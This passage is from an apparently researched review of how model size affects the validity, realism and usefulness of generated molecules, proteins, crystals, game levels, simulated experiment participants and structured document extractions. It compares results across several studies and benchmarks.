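The researchers also measured realism, using the Fréchet ChemNet Distance. ChemNet is a neural network that predicts the biological activity of drugs. To compute the distance, researchers run the generated and real molecules through ChemNet and record the activations of its second-to-last layer, which gives a list of numbers for each molecule. They then compare the averages and the spread of these numbers in the two sets:

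$$d = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the average list for a set, and Σ is the set's covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The subscripts g and r stand for generated and real, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower values are better, and zero means the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

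When each item is a single number, such as a person's age, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real population has an average age of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, a generated set in which everyone is 30 gets 0 for the first part and 400 for the second. The measure therefore captures the missing variation in age, which a comparison of averages would miss.

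On PubChem, the distance did not improve steadily with size. The next table also shows scaffold similarity, which compares the core ring structures in the two sets, and higher values are better.

| Parameters | Fréchet ChemNet Distance | Scaffold similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 3.92 | 0.469 |
| 5 million | 2.84 | 0.722 |
| 32 million | 5.12 | 0.314 |
| 157 million | 5.05 | 0.330 |
| 300 million | 4.95 | 0.335 |
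| 1 billion | 4.82 | 0.340 |

As model size increased from 5 to 32 million parameters, the distance rose from 2.8 to 5.1, although loss fell from 54.1 to 48.1 bits and validity rose. The largest model's output was further from real molecules than the smallest model's. Both measures exclude invalid molecules, so the smallest model's score describes only the 31 percent of its output that passed the check.

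The result is surprising because loss also measures how closely a model's probabilities fit real data, and the researchers sampled from those probabilities without altering them. Loss and the distance can disagree because loss counts every token, while the distance depends on the features that ChemNet extracts. ChemNet alone is unlikely to explain the result, because scaffold similarity also worsened. However, all of the deterioration happened between the 5-million and 32-million runs, and both the distance and scaffold similarity improved slightly at larger sizes. This gives little support to a general rule that larger models produce less realistic molecules, since something particular to either of those runs could have caused the change.

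Two smaller corpora, with about 1.9 million molecules each, gave the opposite result. As models grew from 0.5 to 32 million parameters, the distance fell from 1.82 to 0.14 on MOSES, a narrow collection of drug-like molecules, and from 3.13 to 0.22 on ChEMBL. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 32-million-parameter model takes about 12 passes through MOSES or about 7 through ChEMBL, but covers only about a seventh of PubChem.

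Copying from the training data probably explains part of the improvement, since a model that reproduced its training set would score very well. About 28 percent of the valid molecules from the MOSES model were already in its training data, compared with 2 percent for the PubChem model of the same size. But most of the MOSES model's valid molecules were new, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

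The results also depend on which real molecules are used for comparison. Balaji and colleagues set aside a group of molecules as different as possible from the training data. Larger models predicted these much better, with loss falling from 172 to 59 bits. But samples from the 32-million-parameter model had a distance of 29 from this group, compared with 5.1 from ordinary PubChem molecules. A model can therefore assign reasonable probabilities to unusual molecules and still rarely generate any.

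### Searching for useful molecules

Drug designers usually want molecules with particular properties rather than a random set of realistic ones. The researchers therefore continued training the models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rates each generated molecule and training makes highly rated ones more likely. They used 22 optimisation tasks from an existing benchmark and allowed 10,000 ratings per task. The score for each task runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds better molecules or finds good ones earlier.

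The total score rose from 16.45 at 5 million parameters to 16.68 at 1 billion, out of a possible 22, while the loss fell by about 9 bits per molecule. The 5-million model also beat the two earlier methods in the comparison, which scored 16.30 and 14.01. In a second test, the models searched for molecules that bind to five proteins. The combined score, where lower is better, went from −63.0 at 0.5 million parameters to −65.8 at 5 million and −66.2 at 1 billion.

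The total stayed flat, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. On one task the score rose from 0.73 at 32 million parameters to 0.90 at 300 million, and on another it fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Repeated runs of the second task varied by about as much as this fall, so many of these changes may be noise.

Some of the saturation is a ceiling effect, because the model with 32 million parameters already scored 0.9 or above on six of the 22 tasks. Balaji and colleagues argue that the benchmarks mostly measure how well reinforcement learning uses the ratings. On this view, the original model only has to propose valid and varied molecules, and a small one can do that. They also cite work by Medina and others in which the rate of promising molecules under reinforcement learning levelled off as models grew.

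For this kind of search, the billion-parameter model's extra parameters brought almost no benefit. Training it takes about 40,000 times as much computation as training the 5-million-parameter model, and each reinforcement-learning update takes about 200 times as much.

### Proteins

The evidence for larger models is more favourable in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and researchers write it as a string with one letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. Almost any string of these letters is syntactically valid, but it is harder to generate a protein that a cell can make and that folds into a stable shape. Protein models can fail at this by repeating the same short pattern.

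*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) introduced ProGen3, a family of mixture-of-experts models from the company Profluent. The models range from 112 million to 46 billion parameters, according to Profluent, and the largest trained on 1.5 trillion tokens from a collection of 3.4 billion natural proteins. The researchers made some of the generated proteins in the laboratory and found that larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families (groups with a common evolutionary origin).

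Larger models generated a wider range of proteins, but the individual proteins were apparently no more successful. According to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), cells typically produced the proteins from all the tested models at about the same level as natural proteins from the same families. The company measured diversity by grouping generated proteins that shared at least 30 percent of their sequence and counting the groups. The 46-billion-parameter model produced 59 percent more groups than the 3-billion-parameter model and 198 percent more than the 339-million-parameter model.

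These figures also imply diminishing returns. Diversity grew by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in size between 339 million and 3 billion parameters, and by about 1.5 above that. Profluent sells access to its models and has a commercial interest in showing that size helps. Air Street Press' *Biology has scaling laws too*, a venture investor's summary of the work, adds that larger models generated more valid sequences and repeated themselves less, but it gives no figures.

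Another set of laboratory tests found a difference in the success rate itself. Microsoft tested proteins from its Dayhoff models and found that cells produced 35.7 percent of those from a model with 3 billion parameters. The rate was 51.7 percent for a 170-million-parameter model whose training data included artificial sequences based on protein structures. That was 1.875 times the rate of another 170-million-parameter model trained without those sequences, which implies a baseline of about 28 percent. The larger model's lead over that baseline can't be attributed to size alone, because it also had a larger dataset. The change in training data improved the rate much more than the change in scale.

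### Why the domains differ

The chemistry and biology results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The two main studies are compatible on the success of individual outputs. The validity of molecules barely changed above 32 million parameters, and cells produced ProGen3's proteins at roughly natural levels whatever the model size. Larger ProGen3 models did, however, generate a wider variety of proteins.

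NovoMolGen's measure of diversity stayed almost constant, at 0.88 to 0.89, but it averages the dissimilarity between pairs of molecules, so it could easily miss the kind of gain that Profluent reported. If one set draws equally from 100 families and another from 1,000, two random members belong to different families 99 percent of the time in the first set and 99.9 percent in the second, so the average hardly changes. Counting distinct families would show the difference. The drop in scaffold similarity still suggests that the larger chemical models did not match the real range of structures better, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the disagreement.

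The training data may be another explanation. Every natural protein in a database comes from an organism in which evolution has had a chance to remove sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts these sequences better is likely to learn something about function. Balaji and colleagues point out that people who compile chemical libraries instead choose molecules for coverage and ease of synthesis, so the strongest pattern in the data is how to write a molecule that someone can make. This argument fits the early saturation of chemical validity, but it can't be complete, because work that the same researchers cite found limits to the benefits of scale for protein and DNA models too.

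The studies also differ in model size and output length. NovoMolGen's largest model has 1 billion parameters, which is near the lower end of ProGen3's range. Proteins in ProGen3's database average about 320 amino acids, roughly seven times the number of tokens in a PubChem molecule. Longer outputs have more places where an error can occur, and a database of billions of proteins contains many rare families that perhaps only a large model has the capacity to learn.

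Code differs from both because each problem has its own specification. A model that generates a molecule without a prompt can rely on common patterns, because any valid result will do. A Python program must do what its description specifies, and the descriptions vary without limit. This would explain why correctness was still rising at 137 billion parameters in the experiment by Austin and colleagues, while the validity of molecules had nearly levelled off in models thousands of times smaller.

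The optimisation tasks in chemistry also have specifications, but there the model can learn from thousands of scores. That much feedback may let a small model make up for what it did not learn in training. ProGen3's developers used a limited amount of laboratory data, and their larger models benefited more from it. Profluent reports that for the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured protein quality rose from 33.1 to 67.3 percent. If the amount of feedback explains the difference between the chemistry and protein results, larger chemical models should outperform smaller ones when scores are scarce. Balaji and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the number of scores in future benchmarks, which would test this.

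## Comparing sizes within one released model family

Many research groups can download several models from a released family and give them all the same task, even though few can afford to train a 70-billion-parameter model themselves.

Members of a family usually share an architecture, a token vocabulary and much of their training text. This rules out some explanations for differences between unrelated models, such as a very different mix of languages in training. But members of a family can still differ in more than size. The maker may train larger members on more text, as Google did with Gemma 3, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its full-size model. Instruction tuning can also differ between members, and even identical tuning may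 affect a large model differently from a small one.

### Crystals from three sizes of Llama 2

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Generate Stable Inorganic Materials as Text*, Gruver, Sriram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, training each one further on 45,231 known stable materials.

A crystal is a small box of atoms, called the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The text format gives the lengths of the box's edges, the angles between them, and the element and three coordinates of each atom. An average crystal takes about 100 tokens. The researchers sampled 10,000 crystals from each model. When software could not parse a sample, they drew another, so their results don't measure syntactic validity.

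They measured domain validity with two checks. A crystal is structurally valid if its atoms do not overlap, and its composition is valid if the electric charges cancel out. A crystal that passes both may still be useless because it can decompose into other materials with lower energy. The researchers therefore used a neural network, M3GNet, to estimate how far each crystal's energy lay above that of the best known alternative. They counted a crystal as metastable, and so possibly useful, if this gap was below 0.1 electronvolts per atom. They repeated the estimate for these candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a slower and more accurate method from quantum physics, and counted a crystal as stable if its energy was lower than that of any known alternative.

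| Parameters | Temperature | Structure valid | Composition valid | Metastable (M3GNet) | Stable (DFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0 | 91.8% | 87.9% | 35.1% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion | 1.0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 33.4% | 8.7% |
| 70 billion | 1.0 | 96.5% | 86.3% | 35.4% | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.7 | 96.4% | 93.3% | 35.0% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 0.7 | 95.5% | 92.4% | 38.0% | 14.4% |
| 70 billion | 0.7 | 99.6% | 95.4% | 49.8% | 10.6% |

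At a temperature of 1, structural validity rose with size, but lowering the smallest model's temperature to 0.7 improved validity as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. At 0.7, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest validity, with structural errors in 0.4 percent of its crystals, compared with 3.6 percent for the smallest. About 35 percent of each model's crystals were metastable at 1, and the largest model produced a higher share than the others only at 0.7. The 13-billion-parameter model did best on the stricter DFT test.

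The evidence on realism is also mixed. Gruver and colleagues compared the densities of generated and real crystals using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. At a temperature of 1, this distance fell with model size, from 3.85 to 2.20 to 1.72, and the largest model reached 0.81 at a temperature of 0.7. For the number of different elements in a crystal, however, the 13-billion-parameter model came closest to the real distribution. They also measured coverage, the share of real test crystals that resemble at least one generated crystal. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting that gave the largest model its best validity, coverage fell with size from 91.1 to 88.9 to 85.8 percent.

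CDVAE, a 4.5-million-parameter model designed specifically for crystals, did better than the much larger Llama 2 models on some of these measures. It produced no structurally invalid crystals and matched real densities slightly better than any of them, but only 28.8 percent of its crystals were metastable.

### Symmetry and novelty

Gruver and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned a basic symmetry. If every atom in a unit cell moves the same distance in the same direction, and any atom that leaves the cell re-enters on the opposite side, the crystal is unchanged. For example, a shift of 0.20 along one edge moves an atom from 0.88 to 0.08. The text describing the crystal changes, but a model that has fully learned the symmetry gives both versions the same probability.

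The test uses perplexity, PPL, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a crystal s and a set of random shifts g, the researchers calculated

$$\text{IPT}(s) = \text{mean}_g\,\text{PPL}(g(s)) - \min_g\,\text{PPL}(g(s))$$

The result is zero if shifting the crystal makes no difference. The calculation used 20 shifts for each of 500 test crystals and adjusted for differences in overall perplexity. Larger models had lower values, so they had learned the symmetry better. All three models were trained on randomly shifted crystals, so each had the chance to learn it.

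Among the metastable crystals, larger models produced fewer novel structures but more novel compositions. A structure counted as novel if it was sufficiently different from every crystal in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of structural novelty was far above that of real crystals held out of the training data, while the two larger models' rates were slightly below it. The larger models' lower novelty is therefore not necessarily a sign of copying. By this measure they were more realistic, although someone searching for unusual structures might prefer the small model.

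These differences may not come from parameter count alone. With limited computing power, the researchers trained the smallest model for 65 passes through the data in batches of 256 crystals, and the largest for 21 passes in batches of 32. The largest model was trained on each crystal about a third as often but received about 2.6 times as many weight updates. They also left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones, which had 3.5 million parameters for the smallest model and 35 million for the largest. They chose the best model they could train at each size, and it is unclear which size these differences in training favoured.

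Speed may matter more than the success rate for someone who can filter the results automatically. On one graphics processor, the smallest model generated 67,814 crystals an hour and the largest 8,774. Multiplying by each model's best metastable rate gives about 23,800 and 4,400 metastable crystals an hour, before removing duplicates.

### A stricter test of stability

A crystal with low energy can still fall apart if a small disturbance pushes its atoms towards a different arrangement. A crystal is dynamically stable if its atoms return to their places after the disturbance. *PhononBench* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 133,838 crystals from seven generators by computing how the atoms vibrate. If a vibration would grow instead of dying down, its frequency is an imaginary number, which the researchers write as a negative number. Small negative values can also come from approximations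 in the calculation, so the paper reports results for several cut-offs.

Of the crystals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 21.7 percent were dynamically stable at the strictest cut-off, −0.001 terahertz, and 32.5 percent were stable at −0.1 terahertz, the cut-off that the researchers used for their main comparison. MatterGen, a specialist model trained on the same data, reached 45.05 percent at −0.1 terahertz with 53.7 million parameters, while Llama 2 has about 1,300 times as many. MatterGen works with atoms' positions in space instead of text, which probably makes it easier to learn realistic distances between neighbouring atoms. Training MatterGen on a different collection of crystals raised its rate to 57.9 percent at the same size.

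All these rates are probably too high. The researchers computed the vibrations with a neural network, and when they checked 120 crystals against DFT, they found that the network had classified about a quarter of the unstable ones as stable.

The benchmark includes only the largest Llama 2 model, so it can't confirm the trend with size that Gruver and colleagues found. It does include two sizes of CrystaLLM, a language model for crystal files. At −0.1 terahertz, 14.4 percent of the small version's crystals were stable, compared with 23.4 percent of the large version's. However, only the large version's prompt included a chemical formula. Adding the crystal's symmetry group to that prompt raised the large version's rate to 31.1 percent, so prompting could account for much of the difference between sizes.

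These percentages also leave out crystals that failed earlier checks. The small CrystaLLM generated 16,000 crystals, of which only 2,074 were valid after Han and colleagues repaired malformed files and removed copies of training data.

### Molecules on request

Fine-tuning teaches a model the notation as well as the subject. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave general-purpose models requests in plain English, such as for a molecule that the intestine can absorb. They compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. Each model generated 100 molecules per request in each of five runs, at a temperature of 1. The researchers checked validity with RDKit, the program Balaji and colleagues used.

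The researchers summarise validity as roughly 0.64 to 0.96 for the 8-billion-parameter models, depending on the request, and close to 1.00 for the 70-billion-parameter models. Their detailed results vary more. One score for the smaller Llama 3.1 model was 0.594, and both 70-billion-parameter models scored only about 0.88 to 0.94 on the three requests for molecules that bind to a particular protein.

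The table shows five of the 15 requests for Llama 3.1. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water, and the researchers accepted values within 1 of the target. "Distinct" is the share of valid molecules that remain after removing duplicates.

| Request | Valid, 8B | Valid, 70B | Meets request, 8B | Meets request, 70B | Distinct, 8B | Distinct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
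| Easy to synthesise | 87.4% | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 38.3% | 5.8% |
| Similar to known drugs | 78.0% | 96.6% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 80.5% | 22.1% |
| LogP of 3 | 87.0% | 98.8% | 14.4% | 68.4% | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| LogP of −1 | 96.0% | 100% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Binds to the protein GSK3β | 59.4% | 89.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 96.6% | 40.3% |

The larger model produced a higher share of valid molecules for every request in the table, but it was not always better at following the request. It met the LogP target of −1 far less often than the smaller model. For protein binding, its share of valid molecules was much higher, but almost none of the molecules from either model met the request.

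The larger model also repeated itself much more. When asked for molecules that are easy to synthesise, it produced only about six distinct ones per hundred. Tao and colleagues did not compare the sets with a real distribution, but a set with so little variety can hardly be realistic. Repetition may explain part of the high validity, because a model that keeps writing the same familiar molecule has few chances to make a mistake. Across the requests that the researchers analysed, validity was strongly negatively correlated with the share of distinct molecules.

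The smaller models may have seemed more varied only because they made more unsuccessful molecules, so Tao and colleagues counted molecules that met the request, were absent from a reference collection and did not repeat another molecule in the batch. Averaged over four requests for general drug properties, the share of such molecules fell from 55.6 percent for the smaller Llama 3 model to 20.5 percent for the larger one, and from 39.4 to 12.6 percent for Llama 3.1. When the request was for a LogP of 3, the share rose from 13.4 to 36.2 percent for Llama 3.1.

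Size alone probably does not cause the repetition. The average dissimilarity between molecules was almost the same across sizes of NovoMolGen, which had no instruction tuning. Llama 3.1's score on a similar measure fell from 0.69 for the smaller model to 0.06 for the larger one when they were asked for molecules that are easy to synthesise. Instruction tuning may have concentrated the larger model's probabilities on a few safe answers. If so, a higher temperature might restore some variety with little loss of validity, but Tao and colleagues varied the temperature only for an 8-billion-parameter model.

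### Game levels and the amount of data

Repetition is also a problem in game design, because a generator that copies existing levels is of little use. Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023), in *Level Generation Through Large Language Models*, trained models to write levels for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They counted a level as playable if it had a valid layout and a search program could solve it.

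The researchers first kept the model, GPT-2, the same and varied the number of game levels it was trained on. With about 438 levels, 80 percent of its output was playable, but almost all of it copied the training data. With all 438,000, only 54 percent was playable, but 97 percent was new. The share that was playable, new and varied rose from 1 to 53 percent, so more data made the model much more useful even though it lowered validity.

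With a set of 282 levels plus flipped and rotated copies, 54 percent of the levels GPT-2 wrote were playable, compared with 93 percent for the much larger GPT-3. The share that was playable, new and varied was 4 percent for GPT-2 and 51 percent for GPT-3. Without the flipped and rotated copies, 88 percent of GPT-3's levels were still playable, but only 9 percent of its levels were new.

This is weaker evidence for size than it looks, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 are successive generations and GPT-3 also learned from far more text. The extra text may not have mattered much, since GPT-2 did about as well on the large dataset when it started from random weights as from pretrained ones. A more serious concern is that GPT-2 may have copied so much because it trained for too long. GPT-3 made 10 passes through the levels, while GPT-2 trained for 100,000 steps, which would be over 11,000 passes through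 the original 282 levels at the batch size of the main experiment. Todd and colleagues also trained GPT-3 only once on each dataset and describe the comparison as preliminary.

### Simulated participants in experiments

Some researchers use language models to simulate people in psychology or economics experiments. The output format can be as simple as a choice between two words, so realism is harder to achieve than validity.

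*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) simulates the Ultimatum Game, in which one player receives $10 and proposes how to split it with another. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. People usually reject very low offers, even though accepting would earn them more. The study used 10,000 pairs of names to represent different players and tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

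The researchers added the probabilities that a model gave to "accept" and "reject" and called the sum its validity rate. They used similar rates for two other tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and estimating a number. The models came from OpenAI, and the researchers labelled them LM-1 to LM-8 in order of price. The table gives the rates for four of them.

| Model | Ultimatum Game | Grammar judgements | Number estimates |
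|---|---|---|---|
| LM-2 | 93.8% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| LM-3 | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.0% |
| LM-4 | 98.6% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| LM-5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% |

Validity was high throughout but did not rise steadily with price, and on grammar judgements it fell. It was high partly because the researchers adjusted the wording of their prompts to raise it before they looked at the simulated decisions.

The decisions themselves varied widely. LM-1 and LM-2 nearly always accepted, whatever the offer, while LM-3 nearly always rejected, even when the offer was the full $10. LM-4 accepted an offer of nothing about 60 percent of the time. Only LM-5 behaved much like people, rarely accepting $0 or $1 and almost always accepting $5 or more. LM-3 and LM-5 had almost the same validity rate, so that rate could not be used to tell which of the two was realistic.

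Even LM-5 may have exaggerated some differences between people. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only about 20 percent of the time. Studies of real players have found gender differences, but not consistently.

Aher and colleagues describe these results as larger models giving more faithful simulations. However, OpenAI had not disclosed the models' details, and the researchers ranked them by price and claimed ability. LM-4 and LM-5 are both versions of a model named davinci, so the clearest improvement may have come from a change in training rather than more parameters.

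### When better answers are less realistic

The trend reversed in the estimation task. Aher and colleagues asked 1,500 simulated people ten general-knowledge questions, five of which came from an earlier study with human participants. The table shows the median answer to four of these, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in parentheses. The base version of davinci had no instruction tuning, and LM-6 is a later version with more tuning.

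| Question | People | LM-2 | Base davinci | LM-6 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 190 (108) | 18 (16) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 240 (532) | 133 (135) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 |
| Days in a year on Mars | 365 (376) | 6 (108) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 333 (884) | 67 (115) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 343 |

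Most people do not know the melting point of aluminium, so a realistic set of answers includes many wrong ones. With LM-6, more than half of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to every question. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. The cheapest models were unrealistic because many of their answers were far too low. Base davinci had neither problem to the same degree, although its answers often varied more than people's.

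The researchers suspected that the cause was tuning models to be more truthful and helpful. The comparison between versions of davinci supports this, but the researchers did not know how OpenAI had changed the model, so they could not separate the effect of tuning from that of other differences.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on models with published sizes. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They measured each model's loss on the participants' responses, so a model scored well by predicting common mistakes as well as right answers. They then compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images.

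The base version predicted people better in almost every direct comparison, at all sizes. Instruction tuning reduced fit by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning training reduced it by 0.14. These effects are small but have grown over time. In the Qwen family, the gap due to instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

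Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were worse at picking the most common human answer, so giving that answer too much probability does not fully explain their lower scores. Describing the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics in the prompt helped little. This matters for studies that use such details to simulate different people, although the test measured predictions about individuals rather than the spread of answers in a group.

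Qwen2.5-72B, a base model with 72 billion parameters, had the best fit overall. Size may well help, but choosing a larger model while also switching from a base version to a tuned one could lose some of the benefit. Newer generations offer no base models of that size, which makes the effects of size and tuning harder to separate.

Tuning can improve simulations. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model with extra training on human responses from some of the same experiments, and it predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on new tasks. But Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that Centaur's answers still diverged from people's when small changes in a question's wording greatly changed its meaning. They recommend checking a model against human responses for each new application. *A comparison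 of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists hyper-accuracy among the biases that simulated users are likely to introduce, and notes that simulations can predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its strength wrong.

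## Benchmarks that compare many different models

People choosing a model for a product usually consider several makers, so a benchmark that gives many models the same tasks is closer to their decision than a comparison within one family. The benchmarks published in 2026 seem to disagree about the effect of size. *EXSTRUCTINY* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models produce more valid output. Singh and colleagues conclude that "Model size does not predict structured output quality." *LLMStructBench* reports that the choice of prompting method matters more than size. Liu and Tatar (July 2026) got no successful output from a model of any size in *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes*.

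The disagreement might arise because the benchmarks cover different ranges of model size, include some tasks on which validity is already close to its limit, and measure different levels of success.

### Format rules that small models break

Sibue and colleagues tested 12 models that can process images on 304 requests for data from 110 documents, such as forms, financial reports and slide decks. Some requests included an empty schema, some named the fields in plain words, and some were vaguer, such as one for all details about the people who signed a form. For each value, the model had to give the text, the page number and the coordinates of a box around it, in a prescribed format. The prompt included three worked examples.

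The researchers checked whether the whole output parsed and what share of the extraction fields followed the format. They also scored the extracted text from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near matches. The table shows the ten open-weight models.

| Model | Total parameters | Output parses | Valid fields | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 93.4% | 37.2% | 38.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 96.3% | 65.9% | 25.0 |
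| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 98.3% | 53.5% | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 100% | 88.2% | 44.3 |
| Pixtral | 12 billion | 99.3% | 94.4% | 42.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 16 billion | 99.0% | 5.1% | 41.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.4% | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 98.7% | 90.6% | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 98.0% | 95.1% | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 99.0% | 88.8% | 61.4 |

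Even the smallest model nearly always wrote output that parsed, but following the field format was much harder. Sibue and colleagues conclude that only models with at least 12 billion parameters produced enough valid fields. The exact threshold is uncertain, since they tested no models between 7 and 12 billion, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Above 12 billion, validity no longer rose steadily. The largest Qwen model had a lower share of valid fields than the next largest, although the researchers ran it with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which may have affected the result.

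Kimi-VL is a clear exception to the threshold. It has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which puts it among the smallest models by active parameters. Its small active size can't fully explain its score of 5.1 percent, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.2 percent. Kimi-VL also extracted text almost as well as the 12-billion-parameter models, but it scored 2.4 out of 100 for box positions, while every other model scored at least 16. It may therefore have made one systematic mistake, such as giving coordinates on the wrong scale, which would invalidate nearly every field. Such a mistake would be weak evidence about the model's capacity.

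The text score rose with model size in both families with several members. It fell for open-weight models as the number of requested values grew. Google's two closed Gemini models stayed about as accurate when asked for more than 50 values, but Google has not disclosed their sizes, so their advantage could come from size, training or both.

Small models also often break format rules in other benchmarks. In *VAREX*, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL extracted 34.2 percent of values correctly from document images. The 8-billion-parameter version extracted 96.6 percent correctly, slightly more than the much larger Llama 4 Maverick.

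*LLMStructBench* shows the change in more detail. It tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on 995 emails of five kinds, including sick-leave requests and IT support tickets. The schemas have about five to ten keys (field names). For the DeepSeek-R1 models, it also counted the types of error in every output that was faulty but still usable as JSON. The last column of the table converts the share of these faulty outputs that had a wrong value into a share of all 995 emails.

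| DeepSeek-R1 size | Faulty outputs | With a missing key | With a wrong value | Wrong value, share of all emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 790 | 36.8% | 76.7% | 61% |
| 7 billion | 601 | 1.2% | 91.5% | 55% |
| 8 billion | 611 | 0.0% | 97.2% | 60% |
| 14 billion | 561 | 0.2% | 96.4% | 54% |
| 32 billion | 666 | 0.3% | 98.3% | 66% |
| 70 billion | 538 | 0.2% | 97.8% | 53% |

Missing keys almost disappeared as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Wrong values make up a growing share of the faulty outputs mainly because the other errors became rare. The share of all emails with wrong values stayed between 53 and 66 percent, with no steady trend.

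DeepSeek distilled some of these models from Qwen and others from Llama, so moving to the next size can also mean changing model family. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the uneven results.

### Prompting compared with size

The researchers gave 22 models the same 995 emails under five conditions, producing 21,890 outputs per condition. Across conditions, the prompt either included the schema and an example or did not mention the structure, and the software running the model either left the output free, required some kind of JSON, or enforced the full schema. "Prompting" here therefore includes constrained decoding.

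| Schema and example in prompt | Software requirement | Wholly right | No usable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any JSON | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| yes | none | 35.6% | 7.3% |
| yes | any JSON | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| no | full schema | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| yes | full schema | 34.9% | 0.1% |

The difference between the best and worst conditions is large, but the worst one gave models no schema, so no model could have known which field names to use. Among the other four conditions, the share of fully correct outputs ranged only from 28 to 36 percent.

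To compare sizes, the researchers used a document score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wholly right outputs}}{\text{all outputs}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{failed outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\right)$$

This score mainly measures correctness, although the paper describes it as a measure of document-level validity. A record that fits the schema but has one wrong value adds nothing to the score. The table shows scores from runs where the prompt included the schema and the software did not constrain the output. Where a cell has two scores, the smaller model's score comes first, except for the two Llama models, which both have 70 billion parameters.

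| Family | Under 2 billion | 3.8 to 8 billion | 12 to 14 billion | 27 to 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | – | 0.49 | 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.39 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3 | – | 0.01 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | – | – | – | – | 0.51, 0.45 |

In the Gemma family, going from 1 to 12 billion parameters raised the score by 0.39, more than the average difference between any two prompting conditions. Going from 12 to 27 billion added only 0.03. Qwen3 barely improved beyond 1.7 billion parameters. The claim that prompting matters more than size is therefore reasonable for someone choosing between models with 12 and 70 billion parameters, but not for someone considering a model with 1 billion.

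Enforcing the schema in software made a very large difference for some models. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model was almost useless when the schema was only in the prompt. When the software also enforced the schema, the model got 298 of the 995 emails completely right and always produced JSON.

Enforcement also removed most of the benefit of size in the DeepSeek-R1 family, where extra parameters had mostly improved the ability to keep to the structure. Without enforcement, the smallest model had a document score of 0.16 and the largest 0.45. With the schema both enforced and in the prompt, the smallest got 390 of 995 outputs wholly right (39 percent) and the largest 417 (42 percent). These counts are 995 minus the number of faulty outputs, since no output failed to parse.

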